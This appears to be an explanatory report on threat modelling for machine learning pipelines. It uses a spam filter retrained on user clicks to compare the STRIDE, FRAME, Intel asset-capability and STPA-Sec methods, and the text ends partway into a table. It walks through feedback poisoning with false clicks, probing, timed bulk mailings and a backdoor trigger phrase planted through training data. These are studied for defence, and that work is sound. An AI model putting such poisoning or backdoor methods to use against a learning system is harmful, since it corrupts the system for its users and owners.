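# Threat modelling for machine learning pipelines with changing state, randomness and adversarial feedback

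## What state, randomness and adversarial feedback mean in a machine learning pipeline

Threat modelling means working out, usually during design, what an attacker could do to a system, by what means, and how its builders should respond. A machine learning pipeline runs from data collection through training and deployment to use, monitoring and retraining. Ordinary software mostly behaves the same way until someone changes its code, but a pipeline that retrains on incoming data can change its behaviour even if the code stays the same. Its past affects its present behaviour, chance enters at several points, and an attacker can study its outputs or supply material that alters its later behaviour. Researchers have proposed quite different ways of finding threats to such a pipeline, and the basic terms are needed to understand how they differ.

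### The parts of a threat model

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, divides threat modelling into four questions about what the team is building, how it could fail or come to harm, how the team will respond, and whether the team did a good job. The list in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is nearly the same, except that the job need only be "good enough". The output is a set of threats, which, according to the Manifesto, are meant to inform decisions after deployment as well as during design. Reviewing threats after deployment matters more than usual for a pipeline that changes every week, because the answer to the first question goes out of date.

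In machine learning security, "threat model" often has a narrower meaning, a description of the attacker. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), begins with the attack surface: the collection and processing of data, the model, and its outputs. It then covers the attacker's goals and capabilities, and includes the attacker's knowledge among the capabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

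A threat model describes the system, the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, the threats that follow from these, and how the owner should respond. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, notes that people who talk about threat modelling for machine learning sometimes mean threats to the system, such as theft of the model, and sometimes threats from it, such as its use for writing phishing mail. What follows covers only threats to the pipeline.

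### A mail filter that its users retrain

The running example is a mail filter. An email provider scores every incoming message, delivers those that look legitimate and puts the rest in a spam folder. Users can click "spam" on a message in the inbox or "not spam" on one in the spam folder. The provider retrains the filter on these clicks once a week.

The attacker wants its own mail in other people's inboxes. It can send mail and click "not spam" from accounts it owns with the provider. It does not know the filter's parameters, but it can check which test messages arrived in its accounts. One threat is that the attacker's clicks train the filter to accept the attacker's mail. The provider could respond by giving less weight to clicks from new accounts.

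*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of voting data from a large web mail provider and found spammers doing exactly this with compromised accounts, a practice it named vote gaming. The attack let spammers' addresses keep sending for longer before the filter caught them. The paper's detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) had already shown that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. A more focused version of their attack stopped a chosen victim from receiving particular messages. Those filters are old, but their design, in which users label messages and the provider retrains the filter, is a simple case of a pipeline that combines changing state, randomness and adversarial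 feedback.

### State

State is everything the pipeline carries forward that affects its later behaviour, including model parameters, stored data, memory and thresholds. A threat model that treats the model file as the whole state leaves out the last three.

One equation describes how the state changes from one step to the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), a(t), w(t))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail filter |
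|---|---|---|
| t | the step | one week, from one retraining to the next |
| x(t) | the state | the filter's parameters, the delivery threshold, the stored messages and clicks, and any record of how far the provider trusts each account or sender |
| u(t) | ordinary traffic | the mail that everyone else sends and the clicks of honest users |
| a(t) | the attacker's action | the mail it sends and the clicks it makes from its own accounts |
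| w(t) | randomness | whatever chance contributes during the week, in training and in use |
| f | the rule of change | the provider's whole weekly routine: score, deliver, collect clicks, select training data, retrain |

The equation's form comes from control theory. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) uses the basic version, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and treats the attack as an optimal control problem, in which inputs are chosen to steer a system and minimise an objective function. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2019) adds a noise term w. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) writes the input as the sum of the legitimate operator's action and the adversary's. The 2018 and 2019 papers use u for the attacker's input, not for ordinary traffic as in the equation above.

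The equation leaves out what the attacker can observe. In the 2019 paper, an attack policy is a function from the observed state to an action, which suits an attacker who can read the state. The spammer cannot read the state and must choose its next action from the observations so far, where each observation y(t) is a list of which test messages reached the inbox. The spammer also sends many messages in a week, so a(t) stands for a series of moves, each of which may depend on the result of the one before.

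An example with invented numbers illustrates the equation. Let the state be a single spam score between 0 and 1 for the attacker's sending domain. The filter puts the domain's mail in the spam folder when the score is 0.5 or higher. Each weekly retraining moves the score a fifth of the way towards that week's share of "spam" clicks among all clicks on the domain's mail. The score starts at 0.90. Honest users do not look at mail in their spam folders, so every click comes from the attacker's accounts and is "not spam". Three retrainings lower the score to 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.46, and the mail reaches inboxes, where honest users start marking it as spam. If 19 of every 20 clicks are now "spam", the next retraining raises the score to 0.56 and the mail returns to the spam folder. The honest clicks then stop, and the following retraining lowers the score to 0.45. From then on, the domain's mail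 reaches inboxes every second week for as long as the attacker keeps clicking.

The attacker made the same clicks in the first and third weeks. The clicks had no visible effect in the first week but got the attacker's messages into the inbox in the third, because the state they acted on had changed. An analyst who looked only at one week's clicks and deliveries could not have told the two weeks apart beforehand.

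### Randomness

Chance enters the pipeline in several places, and it is worth keeping them apart because they give the attacker different opportunities.

The training data are a sample. The provider may train on a random selection of the week's clicks, and even if it uses all of them, the week itself is one draw from the mail that might have arrived. Learning theory states the usual guarantee in these terms. As Papernot and colleagues set it out, with data drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution D,

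P(|r(h\*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where r is the expected error, h\* the best available model and ĥ the model that training produced. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's error is within ε of the best achievable. The guarantee assumes that the deployed system will meet data from the same D, and Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an adversary who breaks that assumption, either in training or in use. It is also a guarantee about the average. A filter can be very accurate overall and hopeless on rare kinds of message, and a spammer is free to send nothing but rare kinds of message.

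Training order is a second source of randomness. Many training procedures start from a random point and process the data in shuffled batches, so two runs on identical clicks can produce slightly different filters. A message near the threshold may pass only one of them.

The outputs may also be random. Suppose the provider delivers a small random fraction of doubtful messages to collect clicks on them. The attacker then learns little from one delivered test message and has to repeat the test.

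The last source, users' behaviour, is the hardest to describe. In the calculation above, the domain goes back to the spam folder only if at least about two thirds of the clicks in a delivered week are "spam", so it would stay in the inbox in a holiday week with few honest clicks. The predictable pattern of honest clicking goes into u and departures from it go into w, though where to draw the line is partly the modeller's choice.

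The difference between w and a is that nobody chooses w, whereas the attacker chooses a for a purpose and can change it when it fails. But an honest user's mistaken click on "not spam" may look the same in the provider's log as a spammer's deliberate one.

### Probing and feedback poisoning

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence its later inputs, data or parameters. Feedback is adversarial when an attacker learns from it or uses it to alter the system's later state.

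In probing, the attacker sends inputs and uses the responses to choose the next ones. The spammer sends ten wordings of an advertisement to its own accounts, sees that three arrive, and varies those three. The attacker's knowledge changes even when the filter's parameters do not, and within any one week the parameters stay fixed. How fast the attacker learns depends on how much each response reveals. *FRAME* (2025), a questionnaire for assessing risks to machine learning systems, has four possible answers for what information about a model's behaviour the attacker could obtain during training: full access, scores, decisions only, or nothing. If the same scale is applied to a filter in use, the spammer gets decisions only. *FRAME* also includes a question about how often the owner retrains the model, which determines how long a prober's findings remain useful.

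In feedback poisoning, the attacker supplies ratings, labels, reports or content that the system will later learn from or remember, as with the "not spam" clicks. This changes the pipeline's state, and the effect appears after the next retraining. Papernot and colleagues described attackers who slowly alter a model that learns while in use, and reported that such attacks were already common in spam detection and network intrusion detection. Systems built on large language models can be attacked in the same way. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides these systems into four layers (data, model, distribution and application), with a continuous feedback loop from the application back to the data. It warns that adversarial feedback collected from the application can re-enter the training data and carry problems from one iteration to the next.

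The two directions can help each other. The spammer can use clicks to push its domain's score down, send test messages to find out when the score has crossed the threshold, and save its bulk mailing for that week. Different people can also carry out the two attacks. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of attackers who collude, distinguishes two patterns. In one, an attacker changes the model by poisoning its training data so that it memorises more, which makes it easier for someone else to find out whose records were in the data. In the other, an attacker gains knowledge by querying a model in search of an input that fools it, then passes the recorded answers to a second attacker, who uses them to build a copy of the model.

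### Kinds of feedback loop

The most systematic account of feedback loops in decision pipelines comes from fairness research. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. It draws the pipeline as a row of blocks in which the system samples a person from the population, the person has certain real characteristics, the system measures features and outcomes that stand in for these, a model makes a prediction, and a decision follows. If the decision affects an earlier block, the loop is closed and is named after that block; otherwise, the system is an open loop. The right-hand column below adds mail-filter cases to the paper's lending, hiring and admissions examples.

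| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Counterpart in the mail filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who enters the pipeline | speakers whom a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | users who lose wanted mail leave the provider |
| Individual | a person's real characteristics | recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | a blocked newsletter stops mailing people who never signed up |
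| Feature | only the measured characteristics | a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | a spammer rewords the same advertisement |
| Outcome | the result, before anyone observes it | a high interest rate makes default more likely | a user distrusts a good message because it was in the spam folder |
| ML model | the data for later training | a lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | mail in the spam folder attracts few honest clicks |

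The classification distinguishes having state from having decisions that influence future training data, which discussions of retraining tend to merge. A provider could retrain its mail filter every week on a random sample of all incoming mail, labelled by its own staff. The filter would have state, but its delivery decisions would not influence which data it learned from. Pagan and colleagues call this an "open-loop system with memory". Such a pipeline could still be poisoned, because an attacker could get bad messages into the sample.

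A loop is not in itself a threat. In the same authors' simulation of a recommender system, a sampling loop shrank one group of users from 504 to 89 out of 1,000, while a feature loop corrected an initial measurement error and left the system less biased than it began. They are also wary of the common labels "positive" for loops that amplify and "negative" for loops that dampen, because damping does not guarantee that a system settles down. In the calculation above, for example, every decision pushes the spam score back across the threshold, so the score oscillates forever.

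Pagan and colleagues also use the term "adversarial feedback loops" for loops in which the people subject to a decision react strategically to get a better one next time. A student who studies harder because a college has published its admission rule is part of such a loop. They explain in a footnote to the published version of the paper, which Baumann (2025) reprints in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, that "adversarial" does not imply malicious intent and that their usage differs from the common one in research on adversarial machine learning. The preprint reviewed 24 papers and listed no adversarial case of the loop through training data. The published version reviews 27 and gives one, algorithmic collective action, in which a coordinated group alters its own data to steer the model that will be trained on it.

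For threat modelling, this usage is both too broad and too narrow. It includes the diligent student, whom no security engineer would list as a threat. It also requires someone who reacts to decisions about themselves and wants a favourable one, which excludes an attacker who floods a filter so that a competitor's mail disappears, since they aren't seeking a favourable decision on their own messages. Pure probing fits badly too. A spammer who rewords a message after a failed test closes a feature loop, but one who records the filter's outputs and sells them has changed no block of the pipeline. Collective action is a borderline case because it is mechanically feedback poisoning, but whether it belongs on a list of threats depends on whose interests the list is meant to protect.

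### Three positions

There are three main ways to find the threats to such a pipeline. In the component-based approach, analysts divide the system into parts, data flows or assets and list the threats to each, often with a checklist of threat types such as STRIDE. In control-structure analysis, whose security version is STPA-Sec, they draw the pipeline as controllers, controlled processes and feedback signals, then work back from losses to the control actions that could cause them. In state-based modelling, they write a version of the equation above and try to determine which bad states an attacker can bring about, how soon, and with what probability.

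All sides accept that pipelines have state and that attackers adapt, but they disagree about method. They dispute whether feedback creates threats that a careful list of components would miss, or only threats that such a list already contains under other names. They also dispute whether randomness changes which threats deserve attention or only makes the estimates less precise, and whether finding the threats to each part is enough to find the threats to the whole. State-based modelling also requires someone to write down f, and for a real filter with millions of users it is doubtful that anyone can do so accurately enough to rely on the answer. A practical question is which method helps ordinary engineers find more real threats, and how many hours it takes them.

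## The case for analysing a pipeline component by component

Practising engineers are more likely to know the component-based approach than any other, usually in the form of the STRIDE checklist, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised. A team draws a diagram of the system, marks where data passes between parts it trusts to different degrees, and applies the checklist to each part. It then ranks the threats it finds and chooses a response to each. Machine learning has forced some changes to this procedure, and the reasons for them are easier to see after trying the original on the mail filter.

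### Drawing the mail filter

A data flow diagram shows a system as external entities (people or outside services), processes (programs that work on data), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The mail filter has two external entities, senders and account holders, and the spammer acts as both. Its three processes are scoring (which also puts each message in a folder), the click collector, and weekly training. Its three data stores are the mailboxes, the click log, and a filter store that holds the current parameters and delivery threshold. Nine data flows connect these eight elements.

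| Flow | From | To | What it carries | Crosses a trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | senders | scoring | incoming messages | yes |
| 2 | scoring | mailboxes | messages sorted by folder | no |
| 3 | mailboxes | account holders | messages to read | yes |
| 4 | account holders | click collector | "spam" and "not spam" clicks | yes |
| 5 | mailboxes | click collector | copies of the clicked messages | no |
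| 6 | click collector | click log | labelled messages | yes |
| 7 | click log | weekly training | the week's training data | no |
| 8 | weekly training | filter store | the new filter | no |
| 9 | filter store | scoring | the current filter | yes |

The diagram has two trust boundaries. The first separates the outside world from the mail service, which consists of scoring, the mailboxes and the click collector. The second separates the mail service from the learning system, which has its own team and consists of the click log, training and the filter store. This second boundary lies inside one company. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), also used an internal boundary in their model of a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and gives doctors predictions. They did not trust the flow of labelled data into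 training, because different teams may handle its two ends and because labels are a natural target for anyone who wants to poison a model.

### From the diagram to a list of threats

Spoofing means posing as someone else, tampering means changing data without permission, and repudiation means denying an action that nobody can prove took place. Information disclosure exposes data to people who should not see it. Denial of service exhausts the resources a service needs, and elevation of privilege gives an attacker rights they should not have.

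In STRIDE-per-element, analysts take each element in turn and consider the threat types that can apply to that kind of element. In the mapping that Jaal and Bahsi use, spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities, while tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows. Those last three and repudiation apply to data stores, and all six types apply to processes. The team therefore has 61 combinations of element and threat type to consider for the mail filter: 4 for its entities, 27 for its flows, 12 for its stores and 18 for its processes.

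To shorten the work, Jaal and Bahsi skip any element that exchanges nothing across a boundary, assuming it sits in a trusted zone. In the mail filter, their rule removes four flows and the weekly training process, leaving 43 combinations. Dropping training is odd, since false clicks take effect there, but the clicks themselves stay on the list at flows 4 and 6. STRIDE-per-interaction is quicker still because it considers only the flows that cross a boundary, of which the mail filter has five. Jaal and Bahsi think it suits large systems, but they chose the per-element form, which covers more, for their own.

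The table below gives eleven of the 43 combinations, with priorities and owners for an imaginary provider.

| Element | Type | Threat | Priority | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders | Spoofing | The spammer forges a trusted sender's address | High | Mail team | Check that the sending server may use the domain |
| Flow 1, incoming messages | Tampering | The spammer rewords an advertisement until it passes | High | Learning team | Add reworded spam to the training data |
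| Scoring | Denial of service | A flood of huge messages delays everyone's mail | Medium | Mail team | Limit size and rate per sender |
| Flow 3, messages to read | Information disclosure | The spammer's accounts show which test messages passed | Medium | Mail team | Limit near-identical messages to new accounts |
| Account holders | Spoofing | The spammer takes over honest users' accounts and clicks from them | High | Accounts team | Detect takeovers and discard the clicks |
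| Flow 4, clicks | Tampering | The spammer clicks "not spam" on its own mail | High | Learning team | Give less weight to clicks from new accounts |
| Click collector | Elevation of privilege | A malformed click runs the spammer's code on the provider's servers | Medium | Mail team | Validate clicks and give the collector few rights |
| Click log | Repudiation | Nobody can show which account made a disputed click | Low | Learning team | Keep a protected record of accounts and times |
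| Click log | Information disclosure | An intruder reads private mail kept for training | High | Learning team | Restrict access and delete old messages |
| Filter store | Tampering | An intruder swaps in a filter that passes the spammer's mail | Medium | Learning team | Sign each filter and check the signature on loading |
| Filter store | Information disclosure | An intruder copies the filter and tests wordings on it in private | Medium | Learning team | Encrypt the store and log every access |

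High, medium and low are rough judgements. DREAD, an older ranking scheme, instead averages five scores from 1 to 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. With invented scores of 6, 8, 9, 6 and 8, the spammer's false clicks average 7.4. A swapped filter might get 10, 5, 2, 10 and 3, which average 6.0. The swap ranks lower, even though it would do far more damage, because the spammer would first have to break into the provider's systems, whereas anyone with an account can click. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), which adapts STRIDE to machine learning, Mauri and Damiani use DREAD for a quick first ranking but warn that it can give inconsistent results because the scores are so subjective.

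In the last step, the provider chooses whether to reduce each threat, remove the feature that creates it, or accept it. It could stop training on "not spam" clicks, but it would then lose corrections from honest users whose wanted mail was marked as spam. Because an account has to show its user the mail it receives, the provider will probably have to accept that spammers can see which of their test messages arrived, and it can only make those tests slower.

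### Adapting the checklist to learned models

Some of these threats fit their labels badly. Jaal and Bahsi classify evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, as tampering with the flow of queries to the model. The label works in a hospital, where the attacker would be altering a patient's data on its way to the model. It doesn't suit the spammer, who writes their own messages, clicks in their own accounts and alters nothing that belongs to anyone else. Every click in the log was really made by the account holder.

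*STRIDE-AI* avoids some of this strain by starting from each asset's purpose. Mauri and Damiani list the data that each stage of the life cycle produces or uses, from requirements and raw data to the model's inferences, and describe how each asset can fail to serve its purpose. They then identify the security property each failure affects and map that property to a STRIDE threat. The table shows four of their seven data assets, with mail-filter examples added on the right.

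| Data asset | How it fails | Properties at stake | STRIDE threats | In the mail filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | enough items or labels are missing, false or altered | authenticity, integrity | spoofing, tampering | false "not spam" clicks |
| Validation data, used to decide when to stop training | one altered item may be enough to end training too soon | integrity, availability | tampering, denial of service | a mislabelled message in the validation set |
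| Held-out test cases, used to check a model in production | accuracy on them stops matching the business goal | integrity, confidentiality, availability | tampering, disclosure, denial of service | last year's spam, on which the filter still does well |
| Inferences | they carry little useful information | authenticity, integrity, availability, authorisation | spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | nearly the same score for every message |

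Some of the properties needed new definitions. Mauri and Damiani consider a model available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a filter that responds instantly but gives every input the same score counts as unavailable. Training data are confidential if someone who observes the model in use can infer no more about any one entry than they could from a model trained with a random entry in its place.

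Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. Data logger cards at the power stations sign the sensor readings, and the company's platform then adds labels and sends the data on for training. An attacker could inject false readings or flip the labels on real ones. The signatures rule out the false readings but do not protect the labels, which the platform adds after the cards have signed. The mail filter has the same weakness, because confirming which domain sent a message does not show whether the clicks on it are honest.

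How a team draws the model also affects which threats the team finds. One earlier study drew the model as an external entity, which leaves only spoofing and repudiation to consider, so the analysis does not prompt anyone to consider tampering with the model or stealing it. Jaal and Bahsi drew the model registry as a data store because it answers queries and does not usually start connections. Their whole diagram has 2 entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 flows. The machine learning part, with 4 processes, 1 store and 9 flows, yielded 18 threats, of which 8 were attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoning, and 10 were conventional, such as denial of service.

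Four experts from the pair's professional networks reviewed the result. They agreed that the threats were relevant, but between them wanted it to include insiders, backdoor attacks and some measure of impact. Their agreement is decent evidence that the listed threats are real, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete, especially since they named omissions.

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and describes 78 risks, many with suggested controls. Engineers can map their own system onto the nine components and use the risks as a starting point. The work comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of such systems. The group includes careless engineering as well as attacks because it holds that no fragile system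 can be secure, and it admits that the resulting list is "somewhat dauntingly large".

In the group's view, ten of the 78 risks arise only at the level of the whole system or across several components. Some apply to any software, such as malicious insiders, denial of service and data that an attacker alters between components. Others depend on how people and larger systems use the model. A later decision process may spread the model's errors, or the model may raise so many false alarms that everyone ignores it. In the mail filter, users who keep finding invoices in the spam folder may start opening everything there, including the phishing messages that the filter had caught. A component-based analysis can therefore include system-wide risks, although these ten come from the analysts' experience and no step of the method generates them.

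*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), also starts from assets but describes attacks in finer detail than STRIDE does. It distinguishes eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings that govern training and design), validation or monitoring criteria, and validation or monitoring results. It also distinguishes nine capabilities an attacker can have over an asset: four degrees of reading it, four degrees of writing to it, and withholding it from others.

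The weakest form of write access is "contribute", which means adding data to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. The term describes the spammer's clicks far better than "tampering" does. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, a backdoor attack needs only this level of access to the training data. The attacker adds examples with an unusual mark so that the model learns to treat anything with that mark as harmless, then submits bad inputs that carry it. The spammer could click "not spam" on innocent messages that contain an odd phrase, then put the phrase in its advertisements after the next retraining.

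The Intel method compares two lists. One holds the capabilities an attacker could gain over each asset in the product, and the other holds known attacks with the minimum capabilities each requires. An attack is in scope if the attacker could gain every capability it requires. The spammer can contribute to the training data and change its own messages at will, so the backdoor is in scope. The team says it has automated the matching, but it gives only worked examples, with no measurements of how well the matching performs.

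### Feedback in the existing lists

These methods already cover a good deal of feedback. McGraw and colleagues rank the manipulation of systems that keep learning during use third among their top ten risks. Elsewhere they warn that confidence scores help an attacker probe a system by adjusting an input until it succeeds. They also list loops, giving the example of Google Translate, which is rumoured to have once trained on web pages it had translated itself. They list the same loop three times, under raw data, inputs and outputs, because it passes through all three components.

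Their controls are less well suited to the mail filter. One is for engineers to look for loops in data streams and avoid them, but the provider could do that only by no longer learning from its users' clicks. A more useful one is to return a system that learns in production to a known state from time to time, which limits how long an attacker has to work on it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat retraining pipelines as a route into the training data, and record how an attacker's capability over one asset extends, usually in weaker form, to the assets that depend on it. For instance, an attacker who can falsify validation results can influence the choice of hyperparameters. Monitoring results count as an asset because the owner uses them to decide what data to collect and when to retrain. Analysts can therefore trace an attacker's influence through several stages of the pipeline.

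The questionnaire in *FRAME*, which as mentioned covers retraining and what an attacker can observe, turns such facts into a ranking. Each attack has a set of conditions, such as the ability to alter training data or the amount of feedback that the model gives in use. The owner's answers become scores between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies them:

F(a) = Score(f₁) × Score(f₂) × … × Score(fₖ)

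where F(a) is the feasibility of attack a and f₁ to fₖ are its conditions. One impossible condition brings the product to zero. The program rescales F(a), multiplies it by the attack's success rate in published experiments and by a score for its impact, and reports a risk between 0 and 10. Separate rules remove attacks that need more feedback than the attacker gets. If the spammer sees only which folder a message went to, every attack that depends on confidence scores drops out.

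One of FRAME's six test systems resembles the mail filter. An online shop scores the quality of customers' reviews and displays the best first, and the attacker poses as a buyer. FRAME ranked probing as the highest risk, at 5.98. In this attack, the attacker posts variations of a review, watches where each appears on the page, and refines the text. Attacks that slow the system down and attempts to copy the model scored below 3.

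The shop's staff agreed with this ranking, and three specialists gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six systems. However, both groups judged the program's output after seeing it, and it is easier to approve a plausible list than to notice what is missing. The specialists suggested adding one question, about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring can more easily detect an attack that needs a great many.

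### Why its supporters prefer it

Supporters value the component-based approach partly because it lets people with different expertise work together. Jaal and Bahsi chose STRIDE over more complex methods because threat modelling involves system owners, architects and security analysts. They expect a shared understanding of the system to be worth more than a refined technique, but they do not test this judgement against another method.

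The Intel group argues more specifically that analysing components separately lets people with different expertise divide the work. A hardware specialist may discover that a certain fault lets an attacker briefly change a model's weights while it is running, without knowing what the attacker would gain. If the specialist records the asset and the capability, a colleague or a program can look up which attacks become possible, in this case evasion. The specialist and the colleague don't need to understand each other's fields. The same vocabulary also covers components that a company buys. Most companies can't inspect how someone else trained a model, but they can record what they assume an attacker could have done to it, and why.

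Keeping the two lists separate also makes the analysis easier to repeat, which is a considerable advantage for a pipeline that changes every week. When researchers publish a new attack, the team adds its requirements to the list of attacks and runs the comparison again, without reanalysing the product. When the product changes, the list of attacks remains valid. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with working from one attack at a time, which requires going through the whole system again for each new attack.

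Attack catalogues can supply techniques for a component-by-component analysis. The non-profit MITRE maintains the best known, ATLAS, which sorts techniques by their place in an attack, from reconnaissance to final impact. An analyst can attach a technique for poisoning training data directly to the mail filter's click log. Because a component table is organised by the parts of the defender's system instead of the stages of an attack, someone has to translate each technique into assets and capabilities, but only once. The Intel group regards the two views as complementary.

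The most practical argument for analysing a pipeline by component is that each finding can go to a team able to act on it. In the mail filter's table, every row names a part that some team can change. The accounts team can start work on hijacked accounts without waiting for anyone to understand the whole filter. A defence can also sit somewhere other than the point of attack. For a backdoor in a vehicle's vision system, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest comparing the model's output with that of a laser sensor or a second model, which may be cheaper than retraining the first.

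These advantages depend on the diagram. Two teams with the same diagram will get the same 61 combinations but may find different threats in them, and if they draw the model differently, the combinations will differ too. The procedure is repeatable in the sense that a later analyst can see which questions the first one considered, which is not possible with most informal reviews.

### What the diagram leaves out

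A data flow diagram shows which parts pass data to which others. It shows the inputs and outputs of f in the state equation, but not the form of f or the passage of time. An arrow from the click log to training means that clicks affect the filter, but it doesn't show how strongly, how soon or how reliably.

In the earlier calculation, each weekly retraining closed a fifth of the gap between the domain's score and that week's clicks, and the spammer needed three retrainings to bring the score from 0.90 to below 0.5. If another provider's filter closed only a hundredth of the gap each week, the same clicks would take 59 weeks. Both providers have the same data flow diagram and table of threats, but the first has a few weeks to react and the second has more than a year.

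The list of risks omits accumulation for a related reason. The row for false clicks describes an action, but the harm comes from repeating it. It is not obvious what DREAD score for damage to give that row, because the same clicks do different amounts of harm in different weeks. For the same reason, the list does not help a provider decide how often to carry out the periodic reset that McGraw and colleagues recommend. If the provider with the faster filter reset the domain's score to 0.90 after every second retraining, the score would never fall below 0.58 and the attack would fail. A reset after every fourth retraining would come too late.

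The Intel comparison also ignores the order of events. A backdoor works only if the marked examples go in before a retraining and the marked advertisements come after it, but the comparison checks only whether the attacker could gain each capability at some point. This errs on the safe side for known attacks, because it flags some whose steps could never happen in the right order. It does not help analysts find a sequence that nobody has catalogued, such as the spammer's use of clicks and test messages to time a bulk mailing. The table lists the clicks and the tests in separate rows with different owners, and does not list the plan that combines them.

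These lists treat randomness mostly as something to protect. McGraw and colleagues, for instance, warn that an attacker who controls the source of random numbers could influence which data end up in the training set. That threat is real, but it is separate from how likely an attack is to succeed. Even *FRAME* rates the feasibility of each attack only relative to the highest and lowest on its list. Its scores therefore rank attacks rather than give probabilities in the ordinary sense. A risk of 6 does not mean that an attack will succeed six times in ten, or within any particular period.

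Supporters can reply that a team could write the missing facts on the diagram. The team could label flow 3 "attacker sees folder only, within seconds", flow 4 "at most 50 clicks per account per week", and flow 7 "weekly; moves a score by up to a fifth". Some of the methods already cover part of this information. McGraw and colleagues tell engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, and the registry in Jaal and Bahsi's diagram stores model versions and update times. The query-volume question that FRAME's reviewers requested would add a rate.

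The reply works for simple limits. A note that new accounts can click without restriction is enough to prompt someone to propose a cap, and the diagram shows which team would have to impose it. But STRIDE has no step that combines the notes. Someone has to write down how the score changes and calculate to get from "weekly" and "up to a fifth" to "three weeks", and that is state-based modelling with the diagram as its source of data.

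## The case for analysing a pipeline as a control structure

Safety engineers have long known that a machine can fail even when every part does its job. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise but did not include it in the software's requirements. The software therefore met its requirements when it treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

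Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats such losses as failures of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. Losses happen when the controllers' actions fail to keep the whole system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding these control failures in advance. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended it to security as STPA-Sec, so that analysts would spend less effort on the attacker and more on the structure that lets a system enter a vulnerable state.

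Leveson and Thomas also state when it is safe to analyse parts separately. The parts must work independently and behave the same alone as in the whole. They must have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine interactions in pairs and then combine the results. The mail filter does not meet these conditions, because its deliveries affect which messages honest users see and therefore which clicks are used in the weekly training. But Leveson and Thomas were criticising methods that combine the failure probabilities of parts into one for the whole system. A STRIDE table doesn't combine anything, so it can still be a good list of threats to a system with feedback loops.

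### The mail filter as a set of control loops

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. STPA-Sec keeps these steps and includes deliberate acts among the possible causes.

The analysis begins with losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. (STPA-Sec calls such states vulnerabilities.) The mail provider might list three losses: users lose money to fraudulent mail, miss mail they need, or have their private mail read by outsiders. The corresponding hazards are that the filter delivers a spammer's mail to inboxes (H1), that it puts wanted mail in the spam folder (H2), and that outsiders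 can get at stored mail (H3). The team keeps this list far shorter than the 61 combinations in the STRIDE analysis because it must be able to trace every later finding back to one of these entries. However, a loss that the team forgets at this stage is unlikely to turn up later.

The next step is the control structure, which by convention has the controller with the most authority at the top, control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The table gives the mail filter's control structure from the top down.

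| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback it receives | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning team | sets the training rules and can block a new filter | weekly training | a test result for each new filter | the test reflects all mail |
| Weekly training | installs a new filter | scoring | users' clicks | clicks show what users in general think of the mail |
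| Scoring | delivers a message or puts it in the spam folder | the mail that users see | none until the next retraining | the current filter is right |

The last column is the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls. A data flow diagram does not show this. The earlier diagram showed clicks only as data flowing to training, but they are also the only evidence training receives about how well its last filter worked. The table records an assumption about those clicks that may be false.

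In the third step, analysts consider how each control action could lead to a hazard. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) lists the usual prompts, which fall into four groups. The table below applies them to one control action, installing a new filter.

| Prompt | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
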